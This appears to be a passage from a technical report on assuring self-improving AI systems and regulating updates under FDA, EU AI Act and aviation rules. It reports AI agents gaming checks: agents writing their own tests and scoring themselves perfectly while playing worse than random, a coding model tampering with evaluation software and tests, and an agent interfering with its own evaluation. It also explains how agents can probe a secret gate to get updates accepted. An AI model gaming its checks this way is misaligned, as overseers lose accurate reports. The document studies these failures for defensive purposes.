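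### A program that runs its own gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that prediction alone is enough to defeat any automatic gate in the worst case. They treat an agent as a program and an update as a replacement program. The gate examines the old program and the new one, and must always finish with a verdict. They define two properties that a gate might have:

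- It is sound if everything it accepts is a real improvement.
- It is complete if it accepts every real improvement.

In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0. Otherwise, its true score is 0. The old program outputs 0, so its score is 0, and any program with a score of 1 is an improvement.

Now consider a new program, Q, that does the following:

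1. Run the gate on the old program and Q.
2. If the gate accepts Q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects Q, output 1.

Every gate is wrong about its own version of Q. If the gate accepts Q, Q outputs 0 and is no better than the old program, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects Q, Q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

In the first step, Q gives the gate a copy of Q. This is not circular, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own code. The proof also relies on the gate always finishing. If the gate ran forever on Q, Q would run forever too, and there would be no verdict to contradict.

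The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does and is higher for some programs than for others. For instance, Q could behave unsafely if the gate accepts it and safely if the gate rejects it. A gate that never accepts an unsafe program would then have to reject Q, even though Q behaves safely when rejected.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every question of this kind about other programs. They also show that an easier task is impossible. In this task, the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of candidates, if the list contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. The generator can propose one program that is bad if the gate picks it and good otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the old program. Any program the gate picks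 is then not an improvement, and if it picks nothing, it misses the new program, which is good in that case.

### What the proof rules out

The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete for every possible update. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that requires proof, like the Gödel machine's, is also sound and more useful, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

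An engineer who can tolerate missed improvements can still require a gate that never accepts a harmful update. The theorem does not show how many improvements such a gate would miss in practice, or that typical updates resemble Q.

A gate cannot avoid the theorem by using randomness or by changing its behaviour with experience. For any gate that flips coins, there is some update on which it errs more than a third of the time. Otherwise, a program could work through every sequence of coin flips, take the more likely verdict, and judge every update correctly, which the theorem rules out. A gate that changes with experience still misjudges some version of Q in each state it reaches.

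Keeping the gate's code secret is more useful, because an agent without the code cannot write Q, although Q still exists. However, the agent can learn about a secret gate by querying it, seeing which updates it accepts, or reading its comments. Detailed explanations of every rejection help the agent fix real faults, but also teach it how to get updates accepted. The construction fails if the agent generates its updates without any information about the gate, but such an agent could not learn from its rejections either.

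The theorem does not cover a gate that uses a person's judgment, because the person is not a computable procedure in the model. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. But a system can learn to influence people too. For example, if a supervisor usually approves refund requests that include a sad story, an agent can learn to include one.

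### Limits that restore the guarantee

Moser and colleagues also prove that a gate can be reliable if it works within fixed limits. Suppose it considers at most B candidates, limits the time allowed to generate each one, and runs each for at most T steps, counting a program as successful only if it outputs 1 within those steps. The gate can then try every candidate and accept only one that does better than the old program by this bounded measure. It will always find such a candidate if the list contains one.

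Q no longer works because it cannot finish in time. If the limit is 1,000 steps, the gate may need to run Q for all 1,000 and then take more steps to reach a verdict. Q would need more than 1,000 steps to run the whole gate inside itself, so it times out and scores 0. The limit can differ between updates, as long as the gate can calculate it beforehand.

This resembles the classic self-adaptive setting. The underwater vehicle's controller used models instead of trial runs, but it also had a finite number of options and a check that was certain to finish.

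The guarantee covers only what the gate measures within its limits, and Moser and colleagues show that a chain of updates can raise this measured score while the true score falls. In a small version of their example, an agent has ten tasks. At first it does all ten correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another:

| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
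|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update meets the gate's criterion, but the agent ends up with half its original ability. This requires no cheating, and the programs never query the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit. In the example, a longer test would reveal the loss after the first update. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

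### Agents that write their own tests

The proofs concern worst cases. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when real language models write both a program and its tests. Each agent began with some initial tests and a weak program for playing an Atari video game. In each of ten rounds, it could rewrite both after seeing the results of its own tests.

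The researchers then measured the program with an evaluation the agent never saw, made up of 30 complete games under slightly different conditions. For example, the game could repeat the previous move instead of making the new one. Seven models each worked on five games, which gave 35 final programs.

All 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, gave itself a perfect score in every game:

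| Game | GPT-5.5's own tests | Hidden evaluation | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

A score of −21 in Pong means that the program lost every point.

Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. It passed nearly all of its own tests throughout. Both problems can arise without the agent cheating. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes every move takes effect may write a program that relies on this assumption and tests that never check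 it.

Guo and colleagues express the difficulty as a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − d

The quantity d measures how well the visible evidence separates harmless updates from harmful ones, as the largest difference between them in the probability of any visible result. If d is 0.1, a gate that wrongly rejects 10 percent of harmless updates must accept at least 80 percent of harmful ones. Tests that nearly every program passes have a very low d, so a stricter pass mark would not help much.

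Guo and colleagues tried two rules for improving the agents' tests. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required each program to beat a trivial opponent. On Breakout, each rule led to worse final programs than no rule at all for four of six models. A test can become stricter about the wrong conditions, and a program can beat a trivial opponent while playing much worse than its predecessor.

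### What an external check changed

The researchers' own method adds a small audit that runs the old and new programs on games the agent did not choose and cannot see. If the new program does clearly worse, the system rejects it and restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether its update passed. It can still write tests to help find faults, but the system no longer uses them to decide what to keep.

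With the audit, the average final Breakout score across six models rose from about 9 to 21.5. Gemini-3-Flash improved most clearly, from 7.9 to 30.0. In 12 further comparisons on three other games, results with the audit were better in nine, the same in two and slightly worse in one. Each Breakout average came from only three runs, and some varied widely.

Keeping the audit's scores secret also mattered. When the researchers told agents the numerical scores, the final result was worse for five of the six models and the same for the other. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. This fits the warning that feedback can help an agent learn to pass the gate.

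It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the audit being external. Guo and colleagues also compared methods on Breakout with the same number of proposed updates for each, using four models:

| Method | Average final score | Average fall from the best score |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Gate based on the agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden external audit | 15.4 | 0.4 |

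Most of the improvement in this comparison came from having any gate that could reject an update and keep the old version. The external audit did much better in the larger experiment, which did not equalise the number of proposals. The five models that completed both conditions averaged 21.6 with the audit and 9.6 with a gate based on the agent's own tests. Both comparisons favour external evidence, but the size of its advantage differs between them.

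An external check can prevent repeated losses but can also keep a bad update in place. In one run, the audit accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the program's hidden evaluation score stayed at 13.8.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Hidden audits are easy to build for games because games have scores. Researchers have also tested agents that rewrite themselves to get better at programming. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proof requirement with tests on coding problems.

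The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few successors. That agent studies records of its own attempts at the coding problems, chooses an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version.

The archive keeps any new version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This helped the search. The best agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, had two ancestors that scored below their parents. A variant of the system that always continued from the latest working version did worse. But a company would need a separate check before giving a version to users, because the archive's rule accepts versions that are worse than their parents.

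Over 80 rounds, the agent went from solving 20 percent of SWE-bench problems to solving 50 percent. Its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included more precise editing tools and a workflow that made several attempts and chose the best. Neither benchmark measured whether this workflow also made the agent refuse fewer harmful requests, as AFlow's similar workflow did.

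Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the changes and kept a record of every version, so they could trace a fault to its origin. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. These safeguards limit the damage a bad version can do, but they do not ensure that its score is accurate. In one run of a separate experiment, an agent interfered with its own evaluation and earned a perfect score without solving the problem.

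### Agents that change how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into suggestions for improvement, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the tasks and another modifies the program, including itself.

The researchers ran the system five times on each set of tasks and tested the best agents on tasks they had not seen. Median accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an existing reviewing program. The first version scored 0 because it did not give answers in the required format, so part of this gain was trivial. In a robotics task, the median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard solution.

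The agents also became better at making improvements. The researchers took the modifying part from agents that had worked on papers and robots, and used it to improve a new agent for grading mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the new agent's accuracy rose by 62 percentage points. With the original modifying part, the median improvement was zero.

That ability is useful, but it also lets the agent learn about its gate. Some hyperagents built their own records of past scores. One noted that an earlier version had accepted 94 percent of papers and was too lenient, then set targets for the next version's accuracy and rejection rate. This is a sensible use of feedback, and the gains on unseen papers show that what the system learned carried over to new cases. But an agent could use the same kind of record to learn which changes raise a flawed score.

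Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the task data and the language model outside the part that agents could edit, partly to prevent them from gaming the evaluation. They point out that every real system has some fixed boundary around what it can change, even if that boundary is only the hardware. Assurance depends on whether the checker is inside the boundary with the agent, where the agent could change it.

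The researchers also fixed the rule for choosing which agents to develop further in most of their experiments. When they let agents rewrite this rule, the average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. So far, there is little sign that keeping this rule fixed holds the agents back.

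Zhang and colleagues warn that systems like this may eventually change faster than people can inspect them. The archive of logs and code changes would then be complete, but nobody would have time to read it.

### When a fixed checker falls behind

A checker that the system cannot alter can still become inaccurate. A test suite may become too easy as agents improve, and a more capable agent may find faults in it that earlier agents missed. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also warns that a fixed verifier can become outdated as the tasks change.

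*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) makes the strongest case for this view, arguing that no fixed reward can remain effective as a model becomes more capable. It says a checker should be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what people really want, and be hard to exploit. Automated tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover only part of what people want. Language models can judge more of it but are easier to fool, and expert reviewers cost too much to use on every update.

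In the team's records of a coding model in training, the model tampered with the software that ran the evaluation in 8.25 percent of attempts and with the tests in 3.69 percent. Neither kind of tampering worked well. Attempts that involved tampering with the evaluation software passed 41 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts. Attempts in which the model found a copy of the solution passed 72 percent of the time, but they made up only 4.32 percent of the total.

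The Qwen Team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the model reached its answers. On three sets of coding problems, the share that the model passed by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. These results are good evidence that a checker needs maintenance, but weaker evidence that maintenance will always succeed, because the monitor can count only the cheating it detects.

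A checker becomes less reliable with use, even if its tests stay secret, because each verdict gives the agent one bit of information about them. With a five-hour cycle, an agent would receive about 1,750 verdicts a year, and its updates might gradually fit those tests. Replacing the tests solves this but costs money, and it makes scores from before and after hard to compare.

### Replacing the checker safely

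A compromise is to keep the evaluator fixed for a period and then allow a controlled replacement. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search for better agents into such periods. During each period, a single evaluator judges all the agents while the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it scores higher than the current evaluator on those examples. The system then deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, so it never mixes scores from two evaluators.

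A measurement error can still let in a worse evaluator. But if each measured score is within 2 percentage points of the true one, a single replacement can lower the evaluator's true score on the fixed examples by at most 4 points.

Iacob and colleagues tested this on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering problems. They added a code reviewer that improved alongside the coding agent. The resulting agent solved 82.1 percent of unseen problems, compared with 75.0 percent for an agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation.

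They also found a bias that a fixed benchmark had not removed. A reviewing agent from the fixed-evaluation search accepted papers written by AI 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers written by people. In the new system, each time a reviewer was replaced, its successors earned extra credit for rejecting the AI-written papers it had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated AI-written and human-written papers about equally. It agreed with human decisions 80 percent of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer did.

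These experiments measured whether agents performed better, not whether they were safe. They show that a checker can improve without giving the agent control over its own standards. The system may propose a new evaluator, but the examples used to choose between evaluators, and the software that scores them, stay fixed.

According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), other systems with changing evaluators similarly still validate each new evaluator against an external benchmark, a formal verifier, examples with known answers, or human judgment. This reduces how much has to stay fixed, but any errors in the fixed part remain. For paper reviewing, the examples were past conference decisions. If those conferences tended to reject unusual work, the system would choose an evaluator that copied this tendency over one that corrected it, because the copying evaluator would score higher.

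## Keeping the safety argument current and authorising changes in advance

When a gate accepts an update, it adds one piece of evidence about the system. Engineers still have to explain why that evidence, together with everything else they know, makes the system safe enough to use. They do this in an assurance case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The systems in the ENTRUST experiments added to their own assurance cases after each change, but they could only switch among configurations that their models described. The assurance case for a learning system has to cover updates whose effects no model predicts.

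### An update that undercuts the case

Engineers build an assurance case by stating a main claim, dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and writing down the reasoning that connects them. A reader can then trace which claims are affected if one piece of evidence stops being valid.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to answer patients' questions about medicines, and its main safety claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies are dangerous. The model writes a draft, and a separate filter either sends it or passes the question to a nurse. Before launch, clinicians read the model's drafts for 6,000 test questions and judged 30 of them dangerous. The filter stopped all 30. The clinic can be confident that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts are dangerous and that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 10 of those. Multiplying these two limits gives a rate of dangerous replies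 below 1 in 1,000.

The clinic then trains the model on a year of its nurses' messages so that it will sound less like a leaflet. Some of the case survives and some does not:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a dangerous draft less than once in 100 questions | 30 dangerous drafts in 6,000 | Collect again, because the weights have changed |
| The filter misses fewer than one in ten dangerous drafts | It stopped all 30 | Collect again, because the new model may make different mistakes |
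| The test questions resemble what patients ask | Comparison with the clinic's records | Keep, and go on comparing |
| No draft reaches a patient without passing the filter | Design of the clinic's server | Keep, because training cannot alter the server |

The second row is easy to miss because nobody has changed the filter, but the evidence for the filter came from the old model's mistakes. If those were mostly wrong doses, the filter may be good at catching wrong doses. The new model may have learned from the nurses to be reassuring, and its dangerous drafts may instead tell patients not to worry about symptoms that need a doctor. To find another 30 dangerous drafts at the old rate, the clinicians would have to read another 6,000 drafts, which would take 100 hours at a minute each.

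The clinic could have designed its system so that less of the safety case needed redoing when the model changed. If the model could only choose among passages that pharmacists had written, the pharmacists' review of those passages would remain valid however the weights changed. The clinic would still need new evidence that the model chooses the right passage, and patients with unusual questions would get fewer answers.

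### Perpetual assurance

The case for a self-adaptive system needs repair throughout the system's life. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) calls for a continuous process in which people and the running system jointly supply new evidence and arguments. Engineers can gather some evidence before deployment, for parts of the system that uncertainty hardly affects, but the running system has to help with the rest. In a sensor network, for example, engineers could verify the feedback loop's code once, while the network would keep measuring interference and recalculating its packet loss. If the owners changed their goals, people would write new requirements and models, and the system would check its configurations against them.

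Weyns and colleagues set ten requirements for such a process, including that it must continually measure the uncertainties that affect the evidence and, where possible, reduce them. Their list of uncertainties already includes automatic learning, because software that learns from limited data can behave in uncertain ways. It also includes model drift, by which they mean that a system changes as it adapts and leaves its runtime model out of date.

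Engineers can name learning as a source of uncertainty and still be unable to measure it. Weyns and colleagues use a scale that runs from complete knowledge, through awareness and then unawareness of an uncertainty, to total ignorance. Engineers know that a radio link's failure rate is uncertain, so they can measure it. Before 2025, a developer who trained a model on insecure code had no reason to think that its answers to unrelated questions were uncertain. A perpetual process would have kept measuring the quality of the code without checking those answers.

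The process must also keep producing new evidence. Weyns and colleagues give formal verification of updated models as an example, complemented by testing, simulation and human judgment. For a sensor network, verification can be a calculation that takes seconds. The clinic has no such model to recalculate. It can still meet the requirement, but most of its new evidence has to come from the 100 hours that people spend reading.

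### Assuring the tools

If a second language model judged the drafts to reduce that burden, the process would have to provide evidence for that model too, because another of the ten requirements is that the process provide evidence for its own tools and human activities. Weyns and colleagues give the example of a model checker that produces evidence at runtime, which someone has to certify for that use.

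This evidence is even more important when the judge is built from a language model, because the judge's errors can hide the filter's. Suppose the new model writes 60 dangerous drafts in 6,000, and the judge flags only 30 of them. If the clinic built the judge and the filter from the same language model, the filter may stop exactly those 30 and send the others. The clinic's records would then show that the filter had stopped every dangerous draft, but 30 dangerous replies in 6,000 would reach patients. That is 1 in 200, five times the limit in the main claim. Clinicians could discover this by reading a random sample of the drafts that the judge had not flagged. The sample would have to be large, because only about 1 in 200 of those drafts would be dangerous.

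### Timing and auditors

Weyns and colleagues also require the updated argument to be ready before the system starts operating in ways the previous argument did not cover. The clinic can meet this requirement by keeping the old model in service until its clinicians have finished reading the new model's drafts. If the clinic retrained the model every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, 20 more versions would be ready by the time one clinician had read the drafts written by the first new version.

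Agents with memory leave even less time, because a note saved in one conversation can affect the next. Developers can hold each note until someone has checked it. Otherwise, they need a safety argument made in advance that covers every note the agent might save.

Finally, people must be able to audit the evidence and arguments. The number of test reports is a much bigger obstacle than their wording. With a five-hour cycle, an auditor who spent an hour on each version would do little else. Auditing the procedure that approves the versions is more practical, but it changes the claim from "this version is safe" to "this procedure rarely approves an unsafe version". The evidence for the second claim has to include the procedure's false acceptance rate.

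Weyns and colleagues accept that ordinary testing with a few simple runtime checks is sometimes enough, without the full process. For more demanding uses, they suggest verifying a safe envelope at design time, meaning a set of paths that the system may follow as it changes. The running system then only has to check that its next change keeps it within the envelope. Regulators use a similar arrangement, but they define the envelope with written descriptions and test scores.

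### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before manufacturers may sell them, and a significant change to a device can require a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain permission for certain changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for an AI-enabled device contain:

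- the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the modifications that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA issued this version on 18 August 2025. Knobbe, a law firm, notes that such guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

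For example, a plan for software that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain it when hospitals buy new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92 percent of the fractures in test images from both old and new scanners, and could assess the risk that training on images from new scanners would reduce accuracy on images from old ones. The manufacturer could release any version that met the conditions. If it wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would have to apply to the FDA again.

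An acceptance rule with a fixed minimum score prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates. Suppose the plan instead allowed each version to find up to one percentage point fewer fractures than the version before it. Software that started at 95 percent and was updated every three months could fall to 83 percent in three years, even though every update complied with the plan.

Such a plan works much like the gates described earlier, so it would also need to specify how often the manufacturer must replace the test images. A reviewer has to judge whether the tests could reveal unintended kinds of damage, since the plan's impact assessment can cover only the effects its writers thought of.

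A manufacturer can also build the learning into the device from the beginning. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin pump system made by Beta Bionics for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. The software starts with only the user's body weight and a stream of readings from a glucose sensor. It then learns how much insulin that person needs and adjusts the doses during use, without needing a new release.

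The iLet shows that a regulator will accept learning in operation under favourable conditions. The software learns one patient's needs for one drug, which places it at step 2, tuning parameters inside a fixed structure. Its sensor measures the quantity that matters most, so a series of bad doses is soon visible. A chatbot that retrains on its conversations lacks both this narrow scope for learning and this direct measurement.

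### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company that develops such a system (the "provider") must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) currently requires a new assessment for any "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

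Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time, so announcing that a system will learn is not enough to obtain the exemption. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels research centre, concludes that the learned changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

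The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a system is already on the market when the requirements take effect, they generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The general rule gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems, including changes that would make them safer.

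The Act also differs from the American scheme in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's change control plan, but under Article 43 of the Act, providers of systems for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, assess their own systems. Such a provider chooses the range of permitted learning and also judges whether it is safe. The authorities can intervene later, but no independent body has to approve the range before the system starts learning.

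CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. For example, a company might retrain its recruitment software every year on the latest twelve months of applications. The code and the type of data stay the same, but the software's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. The update could be routine if the first assessment covered annual retraining and limited such changes in accuracy; otherwise, it might need a new assessment. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe the permitted changes broadly, but a broad description is harder to support with evidence.

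It is still unclear which changes count as substantial modifications under the EU AI Act. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports complaints from companies that adopted the Act's rules early that its description of the term is vague. According to CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. CERRE suggests that these include examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as the guidance on medical devices already does.

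Even after a substantial modification, the provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This rule is sensible for a machine with a new motor but hard to apply to a language model, because engineers seldom know which of the model's behaviours an update has left unchanged.

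### When a permitted update upsets another system

CERRE gives an example in which a hospital may become less safe even though every company follows the rules. Four vendors supply AI systems for surgery. System A estimates each patient's risk before the operation. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set the alarms that warn nurses if a patient deteriorates after surgery. Patients with a high risk score get more sensitive alarms. System D then uses C's output to help allocate beds.

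A's vendor releases an update, covered by its change control plan, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. On its own, the update is an improvement and probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something different, and the other vendors tested B and C with the old ones. Suppose an 80-year-old patient who used to receive a high score now gets a lower one. The new score may be a better estimate of the risk of death, but it causes C to set less sensitive alarms than its designers intended for someone of that age and condition. C can therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

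Weyns and colleagues list "multiple ownership" as a source of uncertainty, because the owner of one component may change it without telling the people who combined it with others. In assume-guarantee terms, C's vendor made an assumption about what a high score means, and A's plan did not guarantee that the assumption would stay true. The hospital could ask A's vendor to include the downstream systems in its tests, or run the old and new scores side by side for a month before switching. A's permission to update does not require either step.

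### Aviation guidance in 2026

Aviation regulators and standards bodies have been more cautious. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 excludes learning in operation. In their August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, if a model retrained itself, its qualification would cover only the old weights.

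Even for frozen models, engineers can use the draft only up to level C on aviation's software assurance scale, which runs from E (a failure would not affect safety) to A (a failure could be catastrophic). A neural network with as much control over a passenger aircraft as the one in NASA's F-15 had over that jet would probably need a level above C, even if it never learned in flight.

SAE International and EUROCAE originally aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October, the responsible EUROCAE working group's web page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The group also plans a report by June 2027 on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

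The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also developing guidance. It presented Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and limited it to machine learning. In 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and covers more autonomous systems, including operations in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

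The addition of reinforcement learning does not permit learning in flight. Engineers can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, freeze its weights and then test it like any other network. The controller on the Cessna described earlier learned during the flight, which is much harder to certify.

### How much of the list comes back

A range of changes that a regulator has authorised in advance resembles a self-adaptive system's list of configurations, but how closely depends on what the range describes.

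Authorising a range of parameters can come very close to authorising a list of changes if engineers can analyse the whole range before deployment, as with the certified regions of weights described earlier. In both cases, the evidence exists before the change is made.

A range of test scores is much weaker. The plan for the fracture software permits any network that finds at least 92 percent of the fractures in the test images, and those networks could differ in many other ways. One might miss most fractures in children, if the test set contained few children, and another might do badly with images from a scanner that only rural hospitals use. The manufacturer knows beforehand what score a new version must reach, but learns how that version behaves only after training it. Such a plan restores a written requirement and an agreed test, but not the complete list of options or the model that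 predicts each option's effects.

The description of the change also provides some protection. "Retraining on images of the same type from new scanners" excludes new purposes, new kinds of data and new tools, which removes many ways for an update to go wrong. But the experiments with harmless fine-tuning showed that a developer can follow such a description exactly and still get side effects.

Under advance permission, the manufacturer gives up improvements it did not foresee, or waits for approval of them, and the regulator gives up the chance to examine each version. This exchange is reasonable when the changes are narrow and the tests measure most of what could go wrong, as they may for fracture software. It is a poor one for an agent that rewrites its own code, because the useful changes are often ones that nobody described beforehand.

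General-purpose systems have a more basic problem. CERRE notes that a chatbot that can do almost anything usually has no initial conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare an update with. An agent may even start performing a high-risk task that nobody deployed it for, such as screening job applicants. A company can establish a basis for comparing updates by assessing a general model for one specific use, but it would then also have to stop the agent from taking on other tasks.

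### The safety cost of freezing a model

All these rules make it easier to leave a system as it was than to change it. But a frozen system can become dangerous when conditions change. If a regulator withdraws a medicine in March, an assistant whose knowledge ends in January may go on recommending it. In the gas-sensor experiment described earlier, the classifier that never updated made far more mistakes than the one that kept learning. Assurance that covers only the risks of updating will therefore overstate the safety of a frozen model.

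A simple calculation can include both risks. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 representative tests a month, and that changes in the world add one failure per 10,000 answers for every month since the last update. If a version passes all n of its tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate at release is below about 3/n. Adding the effect of age gives the highest failure rate that the developer cannot rule out just before the next update:

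| Time between updates | Tests per version | Failures per 10,000 answers that the tests cannot rule out | Failures added by age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 68 | over 400 | almost 0 | over 400 |
| 1 month | 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 months | 20,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 120,000 | 0.25 | 12 | about 12 |

With these numbers, an update every month or two supports a stronger claim than either extreme. The versions that last five hours may be excellent, but 68 tests are too few to show it. If the world changed ten times as fast, the best interval would fall to about two and a half weeks. Shorter cycles would be easier to justify if evidence could carry over from one version to the next. This is one reason research on reusing evidence matters for safety as well as cost.

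For many products, then, the objection supports regular releases but does not require the model to learn while people use it. Change control plans help because a manufacturer that already has permission can correct an outdated model sooner. Developers can also keep some fast-changing facts outside the weights. The clinic's assistant could look up withdrawn medicines in a list that pharmacists maintain, so a correction would take minutes and require no training. The clinic would still have to test that the model uses the list correctly.

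A new release cannot help when conditions change faster than anyone can prepare it. A person's need for insulin can change within days, and a damaged aircraft may need a different controller within seconds. In such cases, banning learning in operation creates its own safety risk, and the assurance case for a frozen system should include an estimate of that risk.
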